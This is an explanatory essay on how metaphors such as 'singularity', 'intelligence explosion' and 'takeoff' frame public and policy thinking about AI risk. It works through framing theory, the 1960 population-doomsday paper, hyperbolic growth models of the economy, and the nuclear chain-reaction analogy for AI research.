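# How physics and mathematics metaphors have shaped public and policy thinking about AI risk

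## How can a borrowed word change what people think about a risk?

People who write about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have taken much of their vocabulary from physics, mathematics and engineering, including *singularity*, *intelligence explosion*, *event horizon*, and fast or slow *takeoff*. People who dismiss the dangers use the same words. These terms are metaphors, and a reader who knows something about explosions or event horizons may apply that knowledge to AI. How well a metaphor describes AI does not determine whether it changes anyone's mind.

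Take a forecast with almost no metaphor in it: "AI systems may soon do most of the research that goes into building better AI systems, and AI may then improve much faster." A writer could also put it in any of these ways:

- AI research is approaching a singularity.
- Automated research will set off an explosion in machine intelligence.
- Once machines do the research, we will have crossed an event horizon.
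- Once machines do the research, AI will take off.

Here is what a reader could reasonably expect from each, going only by the everyday or textbook sense of the word.

| Word | Speed | Warning | Control | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Rises without limit towards a date | The curve is visible up to the date, and nothing beyond it | Nobody is steering | No "afterwards" to come back from |
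| Explosion | Over in an instant | A lit fuse at best | Only before ignition | None |
| Event horizon | No particular speed | None at the moment of crossing | Ends at the boundary | None, by definition |
| Takeoff | Quick, after a run-up | The length of a runway | A pilot, who can still abort early on | Aircraft land |

The same forecast about AI can suggest different risks and policies depending on whether it is described as an explosion, an event horizon or a takeoff. Everyone nearby notices an explosion, but a traveller might cross an event horizon without noticing anything. Only the takeoff has a pilot. An official who pictured an explosion would want to keep matches away from the fuel, while one who pictured a takeoff would want good instruments and a trained crew, although the forecast stated literally supports neither policy.

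### The forecast in plain words

*Automated AI research* means AI systems doing the research and development behind new AI. They think up experiments, write the code, run the tests and judge the results. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems improving the design or training of AI systems, including their own successors. It is "recursive" because the AI systems produced in each round do the work of the next.

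An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop of this kind that compresses years of progress into months or less. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it is called "fast" or "slow" depending on how long it lasts.

Automated AI research, an intelligence explosion and superintelligence don't have to occur together. A company could automate its research and still progress at the old pace because of a chip shortage. Superintelligence could arrive through decades of ordinary human work, without an explosion.

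Even "superintelligence," the plainest of these terms, is open to dispute. Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI*, a blog post comparing the metaphors of 2024 with those of 2025, lists it among the "magical and mystical" ones, next to the crystal ball and the oracle. The post defines it as an entity whose capabilities would far exceed human understanding and control. People disagree about whether humans could control such a system, and this definition assumes they could not, while a definition based only on ability would leave the question open.

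### How a metaphor brings conclusions with it

The usual starting point is *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), in which the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson took the essence of metaphor to be "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another". The *source* is the thing a speaker borrows from, and the *target* is the thing described. The *mapping* is the set of correspondences between them, and an *entailment* is a conclusion about the target that follows once someone accepts the mapping. Lakoff and Johnson's example is TIME IS MONEY. Money is a limited resource, and limited resources are valuable, so the metaphor entails that time is limited and valuable too. English speakers accordingly budget their time, run out of it, and thank one another for it.

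A metaphor maps only part of one thing onto another. Lakoff and Johnson (1980), in *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System*, break an activity such as war into participants, parts, stages, causes and purposes, and treat a metaphor as applying some of that structure to the target. If AI development is described as an explosion, the charge might correspond to existing computing power and know-how, the spark to the first system that can do research unaided, the blast to the rush of new systems, and the bystanders to everybody else. But an explosion also uses up its fuel and stops, and someone who pictures only the blast will miss this equally valid implication. Lakoff and Johnson conclude that each metaphor "hides more than it highlights", and that people need several, often inconsistent, metaphors to grasp anything abstract, as when English speakers talk of planting, digesting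 and buying ideas.

The philosopher Max Black had earlier reached a related view that suits scientific words better. *More about metaphor* (Black, 1977) restates and amends his 1962 essay, which said that a metaphor works through a "system of associated commonplaces", the opinions about the source that members of a speech community share. On his account, the speaker applies those opinions to the target, and in doing so selects, emphasises, suppresses and organises its features. One of his examples is "Marriage is a zero-sum game". Such a game is a contest between two opponents in which one can win only at the other's expense, so the metaphor presents marriage as a struggle between two contestants in which one spouse's rewards are the other's losses.

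In a footnote, Black adds further implications, about mixed strategies and playing to minimise losses, that would occur to someone who knows game theory and to hardly anyone else. This matters for words like *singularity* because mathematicians and newspaper readers associate different commonplaces with them. They therefore draw different conclusions from the same sentence, and neither group has misread it. Black thought this unavoidable, writing that "ambiguity is a necessary by-product of the metaphor's suggestiveness".

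It also makes it harder to infer people's thoughts from their vocabulary, as Lakoff and Johnson largely did. Their best-known case is ARGUMENT IS WAR, and their evidence is that people attack positions and defend claims. The critique *Argument is War* objects that "defend", "position" and "strategy" belong equally to athletics and chess, and that the word alone doesn't show which of these a speaker has in mind. The objection also applies to AI. "Takeoff" might come from an aircraft, a rocket, or a product whose sales have taken off. "Explosion" might come from a bomb or from the *population* explosion, which went on for decades and involved no blast. A reader thinking of population growth would draw almost none of the conclusions in the table's row for explosion.

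### Framing is wider than metaphor

Communication researchers study a broader process called framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can define a problem, identify a cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though it need not do all four. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American news, which defined a civil war abroad as a problem, identified communist rebels as its cause, condemned their atheistic aggression and recommended support for the other side.

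"Intelligence explosion" can do all four as well. The problem is a runaway process, the cause is AI that builds AI, the fault lies with whoever sets it off, and the remedy is to stop them. A writer may use the term without spelling all of this out, and many who use it would reject parts of it.

A frame can work without a metaphor. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the outcomes as lives saved, 72 percent chose the programme that would save 200 people for certain over a gamble with the same average outcome. When they described the outcomes as deaths, only 22 percent chose the same programme, now worded as 400 people dying. This is a *framing effect*, a change in judgement caused by how the same matter is described. Wording can therefore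 strongly affect life-and-death choices, but the experiment does not show that "explosion" affects people in the same way. It held the facts fixed and varied only the description, while a metaphor may seem to the reader to supply new facts.

According to Entman, a frame exists in at least four places (the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture), and the four need not match. Salience depends on what the receiver already believes, so finding a frame in a text "does not guarantee" that it influences anyone. In his example of survey questions about AIDS testing, most people supported patients' rights when the question stressed civil liberties and supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health, but a respondent with strong civil-libertarian convictions might reject mandatory testing under either wording.

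### When a metaphor becomes a technical term

Not every borrowed word still has these effects. Black sorts metaphors into *extinct*, *dormant* and *active*. "Muscle" is extinct because it comes from the Latin for "little mouse", but no one thinks of mice when they use it. "Obligation" is dormant because it once carried the idea of bondage, which a speaker can revive with a little effort. In an active metaphor, both speaker and hearer recognise that the word comes from elsewhere. Repetition can make people stop noticing a metaphor, as with "roadblock", which once meant a barrier across a road and now means any obstacle.

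A borrowed word can also become a technical term by being defined. Black imagines a scientist's child who hears of a "field of force" and asks who ploughs it. The joke works because physicists settle questions about fields by looking at the definition and the equations, without reference to farming. A workable test is that a word has become a technical term for a given group when its members settle disputes about the word by consulting its definition and would not accept an argument based on its original meaning.

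By this test, "intelligence explosion" and "takeoff" are partly technical terms and partly metaphors. Researchers use them with definitions of the kind given above, so "a takeoff lasting ten years" makes sense, even though no aircraft takes that long to leave the ground. People who see the words in a headline, without the definitions, have only the image of a blast or an aircraft taking off. A writer can also switch between the two senses, first defining an explosion as a rate of progress and then concluding that nobody could interrupt it. That conclusion doesn't follow from the definition and needs a separate argument about AI.

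"Event horizon" has an exact definition in physics, but that definition applies to black holes and does not make the term exact when people use it about AI.

The philosopher Richard Boyd called some metaphors "theory-constitutive". Sørensen, Thellefsen and Dewi (2021) explain that these express claims which scientists cannot, at least for now, state literally. "Intelligence explosion" does not seem to be one of them. The phrase "automated AI research that shortens years of progress to months" is longer and duller, but it loses nothing a scientist would need. Since the metaphor is optional, it is fair to ask what people gain by using it. It may still have been useful as a first step. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993), who contrast the alchemists' unrestrained comparisons with the disciplined ones of later scientists, quote the mathematician George Pólya's advice on vague analogies: "if you wish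 them respectable, try to clarify them".

### Three claims inside the word "shaped"

Saying that these metaphors have shaped thinking about AI risk can involve up to three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

The most direct claim is that **the words change individual judgements**, and the right evidence for it is an experiment. Researchers give randomly chosen groups the same information, vary only the metaphor, and compare the answers, as psychologists have done with metaphors for crime. They often report the result as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary. If one group rates a danger at 55 out of 100 on average, another rates it at 50, and the standard deviation is 25, then *d* is 5/25, or 0.2. A good experiment also needs a group that reads a literal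 version. Otherwise "explosion" might have a larger effect than "takeoff" only because explosions are unpleasant, and any unpleasant word would have worked as well. Researchers should also test participants again some weeks later, because a shift that fades by the next morning has little influence on what people think about the risk.

A different claim is that **the words organise expert debate**. Experts might hold the same views without the metaphor, but still divide into camps because of it, or spend their effort estimating a quantity because the metaphor has a name for it. The way to test this is to read the arguments closely over time, since an experiment is little help with a dispute that has run for years among people who know the literature. If the camps existed before the word did, the word did not create them. But if a disagreement shrinks once both sides replace the word with something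 measurable, the word probably contributed to it. Entman, drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, also notes that once a term is widely accepted, people who use a different one risk losing credibility or not being understood at all.

The third claim is that **the words alter what governments put on the agenda**. Entman's account of the months before the 1991 Gulf War shows how this could happen. American news coverage presented two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war likely later, and hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Because the effect was an omission, researchers have to look for missing proposals as well as favoured ones. In an example closer to computing, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas contends, according to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, that the word "cyberspace" helped justify the creation of US Cyber Command by setting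 the internet beside land, sea, air and space as a domain of conflict. This is plausible, but attacks on military networks would have worried generals under any name. To establish the claim, someone would have to show that officials reasoned from the word, or that comparable governments without the word chose differently.

Word counts alone cannot support any of the three. A writer who is already frightened will choose a frightening word, in which case the fear explains the metaphor. A sudden advance in AI may produce both more alarm and more talk of explosions, with neither causing the other. Some of the uses counted will be quotations from people making fun of the term, and others will be technical uses in which the word is no longer heard as a metaphor.

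More elaborate counts have the same weakness. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of papers mainly from 2025, describes a study by Cheng and colleagues that collected over 12,000 metaphors for AI from a representative American sample over 12 months. The warmth and competence implied by people's metaphors predicted how much they trusted and adopted AI, even after the researchers controlled for demographics. The survey treats this as evidence that metaphors can be used to manipulate trust, but the effect could just as easily run the other way, with people who already trust a chatbot calling it a friend. The survey also found no academic metaphor analysis focused on the language of AI safety, which is the language most relevant here.

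## What is a singularity, and what happened when one was used to predict doomsday?

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or undefined. For example, 1/x has a singularity at x = 0. Its value grows from 10 at x = 0.1 to 1,000 at x = 0.001, and at zero it is undefined because division by zero has no meaning. Physicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give an infinite density. Most physicists take this infinity as a sign that the equations no longer apply there and a better theory is needed, not that the density is really infinite.

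In talk of AI the word usually means something looser, and it got there in stages.

### From "infinite" to "very fast"

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam put the historical sense into print in 1958 in *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend, who was a founder of game theory and a pioneer of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human life could not continue in its familiar form. He gave the subject one sentence, without quotation marks around it, and didn't say which of the two men chose the word. Ulam (1957) had told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer that the first draft was "written in haste". In the next paragraph of the memoir, Ulam mentioned von Neumann's habit of making ironical remarks about history in mathematical language, so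 the singularity may have been partly a joke.

Mathematicians distinguish an essential singularity from a pole, where a function simply grows without limit. The function 1/x has a pole at zero, while exp(1/x) has an essential singularity there. As x approaches zero, exp(1/x) grows without limit from the positive side and shrinks towards zero from the negative side. If x can be a complex number, the function takes every value except zero, however close to the point one looks. Nobody knows whether Ulam and von Neumann had this technical meaning in mind. If they did, the idea of unpredictability was already present in 1958.

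Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, made unpredictability the main point of the singularity. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, which forecast that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then pass through a change as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge took the comparison from physics, but used it to describe a limit on the novelist's ability to imagine what happens next, with nothing becoming infinite. He complained that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

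Ten years later Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defined the event as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He gave it a date as well, writing that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress, whereas for him the creation of something smarter than humans was the essence of the matter. He was less certain than his admirers sometimes suggest. The same essay describes a world in which hardware improvements level off and no machine ever "wakes up", and Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a 2007 talk of his called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

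The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a much larger public with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), described a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil presented Ulam's sentence as a quotation from von Neumann and read "ever accelerating" as "exponential", which, as the next few paragraphs show, differs from heading towards a singularity. He acknowledged that, mathematically, there would be no rupture and that growth rates would "remain finite, although extraordinarily large". The book's *Epilogue* even put the most that the universe could support at about 10^90 calculations per second. He defended the word by saying that physicists don't believe in infinite density either. When a critical essay, *The Singularity Is Always Near*, pointed out that exponential curves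 are smooth, Kurzweil agreed in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* and answered that "discussions of infinity are not relevant".

By 2011, a *New Yorker* writer also quoted in the Historical Dictionary was defining the Singularity as the moment when AI becomes as strong as humankind. AI could reach that milestone slowly.

These senses need different evidence. No population, economy or computer becomes infinite, so anyone can reject the literal claim without looking at data. Whether the future becomes unpredictable depends on who is predicting, and what. Researchers can measure speed. A writer makes a mistake when he defends the claim about speed and then draws a conclusion that only infinite growth would support, such as that there will be no "afterwards" to plan for. Critics make the opposite mistake when they show that infinity is impossible and believe they have also answered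 the claim about speed.

### How growth can reach infinity on a particular date

Let x be the size of something that grows, such as a population, an economy or a stock of knowledge. One law covers all the cases that matter here:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+e)

The left side is the amount x gains per year. The number a scales the growth rate, and e determines how that rate changes with the size of x. (This e is a chosen number, unrelated to the constant 2.718.) Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^e.

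If e is zero, the growth rate stays at a however big x becomes. This is exponential growth, x = x0·exp(a·t), where x0 is the starting size. Each doubling takes the same amount of time, and x is finite at every date. If e is below zero, the growth rate falls as x increases. At e = −1, for example, x gains the same fixed amount every year.

If e is above zero, the growth rate rises with size, and this is hyperbolic growth. Integrating the law gives

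1/x^e = 1/x0^e − a·e·t

The right side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at time t = 1/(a·e·x0^e). At that time 1/x^e is zero, so x is infinite. The starting size x0, the pace a and e therefore determine the date of doomsday.

With x0 = 1 and a = 0.1 a year, the three cases go like this:

| Year | e = −1 | e = 0 (exponential) | e = 1 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
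| 7.5 | 1.75 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.7 | infinite |

In the last column, x doubles after 5 years, again after another 2.5, and again after another 1.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the series 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... adds up to 10, so x doubles infinitely many times within ten years. In the exponential case, x has not yet tripled by then.

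An exponential curve never has a singularity, although popular writing often uses "exponential" to mean runaway growth. It also has no "knee", Kurzweil's term for the stage at which growth becomes noticeable and then explosive. The bend people see in a graph of exponential growth moves when the scale of the axis changes. Even Kurzweil's "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, is finite at every date.

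A small positive e is very hard to detect. With e = 0.1, the singularity comes at year 100. After ten years x is 2.87, against 2.72 for the pure exponential, and slightly noisy data would hide the difference. By year 50, x is 1,024 and the pure exponential is 148. Two forecasters looking at the same short record can therefore disagree about whether a singularity lies ahead without either having made an error.

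### Friday, 13 November 2026

In November 1960, the journal *Science* published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which forecast hyperbolic growth in the human population. All three researchers worked in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things.

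Von Foerster and his colleagues began with the usual view that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply until they get in each other's way, and then their numbers level off. They suggested that humans differ because people communicate and form coalitions against nature. A larger human population may therefore be better at staying alive and feeding itself, so growth per head may rise with population. In the law above, this means e is greater than zero.

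They collected 24 published estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ, and fitted the curve by least squares, the standard method for making the overall error as small as possible. The result was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent 0.990 is 1/e, so e came out at about 1.01. The typical gap between curve and data was about 7 percent. The error range on the date was 5.5 years either way, which covers everything from spring 2021 to spring 2032. Taken literally, 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

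Here is how the formula did. The growth rate in the last column is the one it requires in that year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |

The forecast was very accurate for thirty years, with a small error on the low side. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists two later checks published in *Science*, *Is Doomsday on Target?* (1975) and his own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987). After that, the forecast failed completely. Even if doomsday is moved to the latest date in the error range, the forecast for 2020 is about 15 billion people, nearly twice the real number.

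### What the authors meant, and what the press made of it

According to the paper's subtitle, population will approach infinity on that date *if* it grows as it has for two millennia. Much of the rest is comic. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the curve backwards and found that a lone "Adam" lived 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. They wrote that optimists who trusted technology to feed everyone were right, so our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death."

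The purpose was serious, though. Von Foerster and his coauthors wanted people to control population deliberately, through a kind of thermostat they called a "peoplo-stat". In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, reports that von Foerster told him the paper was a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to limit population growth before the planet's limits did. Luis Rocha was a protégé of von Foerster and is recalling old conversations, but the printed text supports his account. Their 1962 reply to critics was titled *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. A projection is a calculation of what follows if a trend continues, and a forecast adds the claim that it will continue.

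The news magazine *Time* covered the paper with some relish the same year. Its article, *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, introduced von Foerster as the latest to "cry extinction of the human race" and gave 13 November as the most likely date. It also reported that von Foerster, a father of three, did not really believe in an infinite population, was using the equation to get attention, and wanted birth control.

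On the day itself, *Newsweek* ran *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), an article whose headline ended with the words "they got it all wrong". It quoted the population scientist Joel Cohen, who explained the birthday joke and pointed to the error range in the small print. In both 1960 and 2026, doomsday was in the headline and the qualifications were further down. Readers who stopped at the headline would have mistaken the 1960 paper for a prophecy when it came out and for a blunder in 2026.

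The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that most readers, then and now, get lost in the mathematics, and that the theatrical date and the "squeeze" were so unforgettable that they "pulled the analysis along". That sounds right, since people still discuss the paper after 66 years, but there is no identical paper with a dull title for comparison. His claim is also about what people remembered, and they evidently remembered doomsday without believing in it. The wider public's fear of overpopulation had other sources, including Paul and Anne Ehrlich's 1968 bestseller *The Population Bomb*.

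### Why the fit failed

Cohen's explanation was that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The formula assumes a loop in which more people produce more technology, and more technology supports more people. Both were true for most of history, but in the twentieth century the second stopped being true as richer and better-educated couples had smaller families. This was part of what demographers call the demographic transition, a shift to low death rates and then low birth rates.

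Writers date the break in the trend anywhere from 1960 to 2000. Separating population size from growth rate resolves most of the disagreement. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) dates the peak growth rate to 1968, at 2.1 percent a year, when the formula required only about 1.7 percent. From about 1980 the formula required more than 2.1 percent, but the population was far enough ahead that it took another decade or so to fall behind. MacEachern accordingly says the totals first faltered around 1993. Someone watching growth rates would have seen the break coming some twenty years before someone watching totals.

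The formula would have failed even without the change in family size. By 2020 it required the population to grow 14 percent a year, and by a rough calculation, more than half of all women of childbearing age would have had to give birth every year to achieve that. Human biology limits how fast a population can grow, and hyperbolic growth exceeds any limit before it reaches infinity.

The algebra has the same weakness. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's curve from a model in which growth per head rises with population y by a factor exp(K·y), where K is the strength of the feedback. The derivation approximates that factor as 1 + K·y, which works only while K·y is small. Near the singularity y is enormous, so the approximation fails. With the full factor exp(K·y), the modeled population reaches infinity sooner.

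The hyperbolic fit was probably not entirely a coincidence. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the curve with modern data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1 divided by the population, which turns hyperbolic growth into a straight line heading for zero. From about 1800 to 2000 the points lie close to such a line, which reaches zero in 2030, four years after the original doomsday date. Growth before 1700 was much slower, so the law never fit the two millennia it was thought to describe. Another refit, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), likewise finds that the doomsday curve best describes the first 290 years of the industrial era and that the last six decades follow a different pattern.

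### What an infinity in a formula can and cannot show

A singularity shows where a formula must fail. If the formula has worked well so far, the singularity is useful because it sets a latest date for some change in the process behind it. In 1960, von Foerster's readers could have correctly concluded that the population would, for one reason or another, stop growing as it had well before November 2026.

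The formula does not describe what happens instead. Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The date of the peak and the steepness of the fall come from the function he chose, which is symmetrical about the old singularity. The United Nations expects the peak roughly half a century later. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier used a function that levels off without falling. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette calculated a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted it as a sign of an abrupt transition to a new regime, which they thought had already begun. These researchers all accept that growth was hyperbolic, but they disagree about what comes after because the past curve does not determine it.

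The change before a predicted singularity can be large even though the infinity itself is impossible. World population grew from 3 billion in 1960 to just over 8 billion in 2023. Anyone who rejected the doomsday paper because populations can't be infinite was right about that, but another 5 billion people still needed food, schools and housing.

A formula that wrongly predicts an infinity can still warn of a real problem, as one in aerodynamics did. A standard formula for the pressure on a wing is accurate at low speeds but gives infinite pressure at the speed of sound. The real pressure stays finite, and aircraft have flown faster than sound since 1947. But shock waves form and drag rises steeply near that speed, and engineers had to redesign wings to cope with them. Vinge compared the approach of his Singularity to a shock in a fast-moving gas.

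*The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a blog post, argues that the Singularity has already happened, that it is usually called the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. Technology in that period grew exponentially and unpredictably, and it disoriented everybody who lived through it. The period is a fair candidate for a singularity by Vinge's test, which is whether old models must be discarded, but it is not a mathematical singularity because nothing became infinite.

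### Has the economy been heading for a singularity?

Population is an awkward measure to apply to AI, since computers don't reproduce. Economists have asked the same question about total output, which may be a better measure of a society's ability to innovate.

Roodman, working for the funder Open Philanthropy, studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In that time it rose from about $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion, in 1990 dollars, though the early figures are educated guesses. He fitted a growth law like the one above, adding random shocks to represent plagues, wars and inventions. He hoped the randomness would make infinite output only a possibility. But when he ran the model forward from 2019, output was almost certain to become infinite, with a median date of 2047 and a 95 percent range of 16 years either side.

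Those odds hold only if the model is right, and Roodman's own test suggests it is not quite right. For each date, he fitted the model to the earlier data and compared the next observation with the model's simulated histories. If the model were correct, the observations should have been spread evenly from the low end of the simulations to the high end. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was in each case higher than in at least nine out of ten simulations. All four observations since 1990 were on the low side, so recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. Roodman takes the exercise as evidence that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could collapse as well as explode, not as a forecast of infinite output.

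In a 2021 paper called *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus asked what signs an economy would show if computing were about to push growth upwards without limit, rather than relying on the long curve of past growth. In his model, growth accelerates if information technology can substitute for ordinary labour and capital, because cheap computing then takes over more and more of production. Otherwise, the scarcity of those ordinary inputs limits growth. He looked for the signs in economic statistics and concluded that the singularity was not near. His figures, like Roodman's, come from before AI systems did much research, so they can't rule out that AI will speed up growth later.

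World output accelerated over ten thousand years, yet income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. The demographic transition is again the proposed explanation in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021). Growth sped up while extra output led to more people, who had more ideas, and stopped speeding up once extra output no longer increased the population. Davidson's commentary, *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, adds that ideas become harder to find, so in the most plausible models even steady exponential growth needs an exponentially growing population. On this account, e depends on the feedback from output to population, so it was positive while that feedback worked and fell when it stopped.

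### Could AI restore the feedback?

The best-known version of this argument is *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He labels it very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Alexander argues that for most of history the economy grew hyperbolically towards a singularity in the early twenty-first century, because money bought food, food supported people, and some people made discoveries. Around 1960, the time the economy took to double stopped shrinking, because machines had replaced much human labour but could not make discoveries.

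Some of Alexander's details are shaky. He writes that population left the hyperbolic path in 1961, but it stayed near von Foerster's curve for another thirty years. He also describes economic growth since then as a constant 2 percent a year. That fits income per person in rich countries better than world output, which grew at nearly 4 percent a year between 2000 and 2019. Neither correction changes his main point, that societies lost their reliable way of turning wealth into researchers.

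AI might provide a new feedback loop. If a company can buy more computers and run more AI researchers on them, more money leads to more research, which leads to more growth and so to more money. Alexander notes that the AI need not be much smarter than people for this to work, as long as money can buy more of it. He doesn't expect growth to become infinite and supposes it would run into some other bottleneck, though "things could get very strange before that happens".

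This is a much better argument than extending a past trend, because it identifies the mechanism that has to work, so sceptics can see what to challenge. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that forecasts of rapidly self-improving AI rest on growth assumptions that their defenders have not adequately supported. A reader of Alexander's essay made a more specific objection in the comments, that AI would raise the productivity of human researchers long before it did research itself. Alexander agreed, but doubted that this would be enough for hyperbolic growth. He replied that if one AI doubles a researcher's progress, adding a second won't triple it.

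## Does AI research behave like a chain reaction?

The feedback loop in Alexander's essay runs through the whole economy. A shorter loop runs inside AI companies, where AI systems help improve the software behind the next AI systems. This loop could run much faster because it needs no economic growth or new factories. Most recent writing on an intelligence explosion is about this shorter loop.

The comparison with nuclear physics is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) was answering the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. On that view, a machine given an idea responds and then goes quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also compared the machine to an atomic pile, as people then called a nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile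 causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a big enough pile the disturbance will probably "go on and on increasing until the whole pile is destroyed". Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a few were supercritical and might turn one idea into a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be made supercritical too.

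Turing's chain reaction was one of ideas within a single mind, not yet one of machines building machines. He also didn't think the comparison proved anything. He called it and his comparison to the skins of an onion "recitations tending to produce belief", an unusually frank admission that a metaphor can persuade people without giving them a reason.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, described machines that build machines in a 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine "could design even better machines", which would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make,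 provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that can build a better machine may take longer over each improvement or get less out of it. Improvements of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on can continue forever without adding up to more than 2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Good, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or something else holds up the loop. Good showed that there would be a loop but not how strong it would be, whereas nuclear physicists have a number for the strength of a chain reaction.

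### The multiplication factor

When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some escape from the material, and some are absorbed by other atoms that don't split. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes.

Suppose each splitting causes 0.9 more on average, so k = 0.9. Those 0.9 cause 0.81, and so on, until the reaction dies out after an average total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 splittings. At k = 0.99 the total is 100. At k = 1.1 the sum has no limit. The hundredth generation has about 14,000 splittings and the two-hundredth about 190 million, and growth continues until the material is used up or the heat blows it apart and lets the neutrons escape. The threshold, k = 1, is called criticality. Each splitting works the same way above and below it, and an engineer can push a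 pile over it just by adding more uranium.

The speed of a chain reaction depends on the time between generations as well as on k. In a bomb, a generation lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second. In a reactor, a small fraction of the neutrons emerge seconds after fission, which slows the reaction enough for people and machinery to control it. Operators raise k slightly above 1 to increase power and return it to 1 to hold power steady, so a nuclear power station normally runs at criticality.

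### The equivalent number for AI research

The closest thing to k in the AI debate is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. "Software" means everything except the computers, including algorithms, training methods and data. Efficiency is how much useful work a given amount of computing power does. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient.

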